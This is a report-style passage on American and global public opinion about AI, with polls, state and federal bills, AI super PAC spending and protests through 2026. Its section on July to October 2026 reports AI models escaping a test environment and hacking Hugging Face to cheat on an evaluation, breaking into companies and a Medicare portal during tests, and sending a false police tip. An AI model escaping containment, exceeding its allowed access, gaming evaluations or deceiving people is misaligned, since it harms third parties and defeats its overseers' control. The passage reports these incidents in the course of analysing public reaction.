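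The market research company Ipsos has a longer series covering about 30 countries. The average share of people who agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous rose from 39% in late 2021 to 52% in mid-2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Pew's series also shows one large jump at nearly the same time, followed by very little change, so a purely American explanation is unlikely. The list of countries changed slightly from year to year, but not enough to account for the 13-point rise.

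Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate questions. In 2023, 54% said that AI products made them excited, slightly more than said they were nervous, and many people must have agreed with both statements. Pew's respondents had to weigh one feeling against the other, which is one reason Americans look much gloomier in Pew's figures than the world does in Ipsos's. But there are real differences between countries too. People in English-speaking countries have been among the most nervous and people in Japan among the least, and the seven-country experiment of December 2025 found a much stronger preference for safety over innovation in Britain than in India or China. Ipsos recruits online, and in poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population, so its averages describe people with internet access better than they describe the world's population.

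## AI incidents, campaigns and bills, 2023 to 2026

Americans' concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, and the share who call AI a priority tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Campaigners, pollsters and company executives have offered many explanations for both changes. The dates rule out one or two, but most of the possible causes overlapped and are hard to separate.

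### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew Research Center surveyed people two weeks later, when few could have used it much, and found about as much concern about AI as in 2021. By Pew's next survey, OpenAI had released a much better model, GPT-4, and Hollywood's writers had gone on strike, partly over AI. Two public warnings had also made the news. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

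Pew ran no survey between these events, so its series can't show which of them mattered. Ipsos found a similar rise in nervousness across about 30 countries, and concern in the United States stayed high for three years after the letters had left the news. Both facts suggest that the chatbots mattered more than the warnings. But the warnings were reported abroad too, and they may have influenced how people saw the new chatbots. They were also an unusual elite cue, because some signatories ran AI companies and neither party had opposed the warnings.

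Governments did little about this concern at first. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Weaker bills pass in California and New York

California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on which rival pollsters got opposite answers, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to assess each model's risks and be able to shut it down completely. Critics said that the costs would fall hardest on small companies, and that fear of being sued would stop developers from sharing their models openly. Some also complained that the bill covered too little, because computing gets cheaper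 every year and models of the same size would soon fall below the $100 million threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a leading AI company. New York's legislature, like California's, first passed a stronger bill than the one that became law. The RAISE Act, which Assemblymember Alex Bores co-wrote, passed in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor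 Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million.

Public opinion does not explain well why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. Concern about AI stayed about the same between the two bills, and few Americans yet called it a priority. The contents of the bill changed much more. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most of the industry opposed it less strongly than SB 1047. Kefauver's drug bill had also lost its most expensive provisions before it passed in 1962.

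Some companies and their allies in Washington tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through a defence bill, failed late that year, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The industry also tried to influence elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state rules and punish the legislators who sponsored them.

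### The disclosures of July to October 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) reported that two models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to any public models or datasets.

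Within two days, on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House and cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical means to throttle their systems.

Other companies then reported incidents of their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian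 Express reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies.

On 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Ortutay (2026) notes in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that the portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and that the government said no personal information had been accessed. On 25 September, OpenAI said its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways. The company announced on 26 September that it was pausing training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it delayed the release of a new one.

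More cases emerged in October. A later version of the timeline, ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), adds that in July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The research lab Transluce also reported crude, unsuccessful attempts in May and June by AI agents to hack Canada's national archives, though it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

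The table lists the main news alongside Navigator Research's measure of salience. The matching is approximate, because a poll taken early in a month comes before most of that month's news.

| Poll | AI among top five issues | Main AI news since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – |
| August 2026 | 11% | Hugging Face attack, Kill Switch Act, first Anthropic disclosures |
| September 2026 | 16% | Meta's incident, technical reports on Hugging Face, calls for a slowdown |
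| October 2026 | 21% | Medicare breach, American government websites, OpenAI's training pause, White House accord |

The attack on Hugging Face was the most dramatic of these events, but most of the rise came after the August poll. New material appeared every week or two, whereas after a single accident one would expect attention to peak at once and then decline, as in Downs's cycle. On 26 August, for example, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the July attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covered these reports and the questions that OpenAI had still not answered. Many of the later stories concerned events from May or June, so the timing of investigations and announcements determined when the public heard of them.

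In early September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Some respondents were probably exaggerating, but few other technology stories reach nearly as much of the public.

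The same poll gives little sign that opinion itself changed. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since polling on the question began in March. The margin of error for the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

### Other explanations for the rise in salience

Personal experience of AI-assisted crime is an unlikely cause. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared Epoch AI/Ipsos polls from June and September and found no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Birkland's work suggests that an event needs visible victims to produce a law, and none of the disclosed break-ins had them. People were reacting more to reports of what AI systems could do than to harm they had suffered or seen.

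Fear for jobs is widespread and has been growing, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found it was a leading worry in September. In Navigator Research's October poll, 49% of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of those who were confident. This is only an association, since gloomy people may be anxious about both. Job fears also built up over several years, so they better explain why people were ready to care about AI than why the share doubled between August and October.

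Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, give people something nearby to object to, and residents complain about electricity bills, water use and noise. On 3 November the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local votes on data centre measures. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Data centres were already controversial in these places, so the results overstate national opposition, but they do show that many people will vote against data centres when they have the chance.

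Some of the people who told Navigator that AI was a priority may have been thinking of a data centre being built near them. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said that people in his focus groups called data centres "soulless" and feared that they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought that voters were angry about losing control of their lives rather than about any one thing AI had done. If he is right, many voters may not distinguish between AI dangers when a pollster asks which one worries them most.

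Harm to children from chatbots has been in the news since October 2024, when a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Navigator's October results are dated 5 October, so this lawsuit can't have contributed to the 21%. Florida filed a similar suit in June that could have contributed, but that was about two months before the rise sped up.

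The midterm campaign fits the dates better. Interest in politics grows before any election, but that alone would not raise AI's figure. Each respondent chose exactly five issues, so AI could gain only if another issue lost. Candidates would have had to talk about AI in particular, and some did, mostly about data centres. But Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities, and the political committees that AI companies fund ran few advertisements in close general-election races.

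The campaign could have raised salience through party cues. In Navigator Research's October poll, 46% of Democrats were anxious, compared with 34% of Republicans. Yet politicians on both sides were sending similar messages. Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon both called for federal action, and the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo took the governors' shift as a sign that they were following voters. Monthly figures on salience by party would help to show whether party cues had an effect. A rise mainly among attentive Democrats would support Zaller's theory.

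The disclosures and the reactions to them are probably the largest cause of the rise after August, because they supplied fresh news about AI itself throughout those weeks. This judgement is uncertain because the Quinnipiac University Poll found that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI agents doing harm by themselves. That would be odd if stories about rogue agents had caused their concern.

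### Has anyone isolated the effect of an incident?

No published study appears to have separated the effect of any of these incidents from that of other events in the same months. The available polls are simple before-and-after comparisons, and most lack data from just before 21 July. This evidence is weak by the standards of research on mass shootings. Engagious's focus groups don't isolate the effect of the OpenAI escape either, because participants heard about it only as part of a longer story.

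A survey already in the field on 21 July, when OpenAI made its announcement, would allow a better test. Comparing Australia with New Zealand could also help show the effect of the Medicare breach. People in both countries read much the same international news about AI, but only Australia's government had been breached. If salience rose more in Australia after 24 September, the breach would be a likely reason. This test would require a survey that had asked the same question in both countries before that date. A similar comparison with British smokers strengthened the study of Ireland's smoking ban.

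### Two networks of AI money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

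The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, but it too has significant backing from an AI company, Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than 40% of it for or against Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really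 served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Five days before the election, Sledge published an analysis showing that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

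The main results, from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, were as follows.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million from Leading the Future's groups for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
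| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
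| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including some whom the pro-regulation side had supported, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere and won control of Congress. These losses therefore don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. That may be true of a few races, but it is hard to reconcile with Buchanan's post-election poll, in which AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%.

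The 1% is compatible with the 40 local victories. Voters choosing a senator weigh AI against inflation, healthcare and war, and AI seldom decides their vote. A ballot measure on a data centre concerns a single issue, so people who care only a little about it can still decide the result.

### Protest groups

Groups that protest about AI itself are small. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. Its early demonstrations typically attracted dozens of people, whereas at least 440,000 people attended the Tea Party rallies of 2009. Members of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. In September 2025 one activist went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices.

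Petitions have attracted many more people. More than 100,000 signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. But signing takes a minute, so it is weak evidence of willingness to act. Local opponents of data centres have probably organised more people than all of these groups, but most of them are not asking for rules on how companies train AI models.

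### Is the public's support real and well informed?

Sceptics can point out that most people seem to care little about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was commissioned for a new organisation founded by Bores, which had good reason to hope AI would rank higher. Sceptics also doubt that people know what they are supporting. Few voters could explain how the bills in Congress differ, and some participants in Buchanan's focus groups saw no connection between data centres and the online services they used every day. Sceptics also object that companies with something to gain have encouraged fear of AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulations that suited it.

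Supporters of regulation reply that the majority is too broad and stable to result from question wording or the work of one company. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report an October University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among people who use AI every day, the group most likely to understand it, 73% wanted the government to do more on AI and data centres. The public also seems able to make distinctions. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% disagreed.

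The Californian survey is loosely comparable to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's from February and March, which asked a similar question and found 65% saying "too little". In October, the figure was 9 points higher among Democrats and 15 points higher among Republicans. If that reflects a real change, Republicans moved at least as much as Democrats, which would count against the idea that Democratic leaders drove the change. But the surveys used different samples and may have classified independents differently, and only the later one was also about data centres.

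Both sides have a point because they are talking about different things. General support for regulating AI is real by any reasonable test, since every pollster has found it for years, but pollsters have hardly measured support for the specific bills in Congress. People can still have a real preference about a bill they know little about. Few Americans in 1962 could have said what a well-controlled drug trial was, though many presumably wanted somebody to require one. The sceptics are right that a poorly informed majority leaves legislators free to choose almost any rule, including a weak one. Distrust of the national government, which would have to write and enforce the rules, is a further complication. In the October survey, 59% did not trust it at all to act in society's interest on data centres, compared with 71% for large technology companies.

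### What governments had done by December 2026

The European Union had gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Legislators passed the Act in 2024, so the incidents did not cause it. The incidents may be its first serious test, since Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic formally.

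The US federal response was voluntary. On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Congress had passed a binding law less than three months after the thalidomide story in 1962, but in 2026 the House was in recess from September until after the election.

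Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes how they differ.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
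| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan (D) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which is close to the slowdown most Americans say they want. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.
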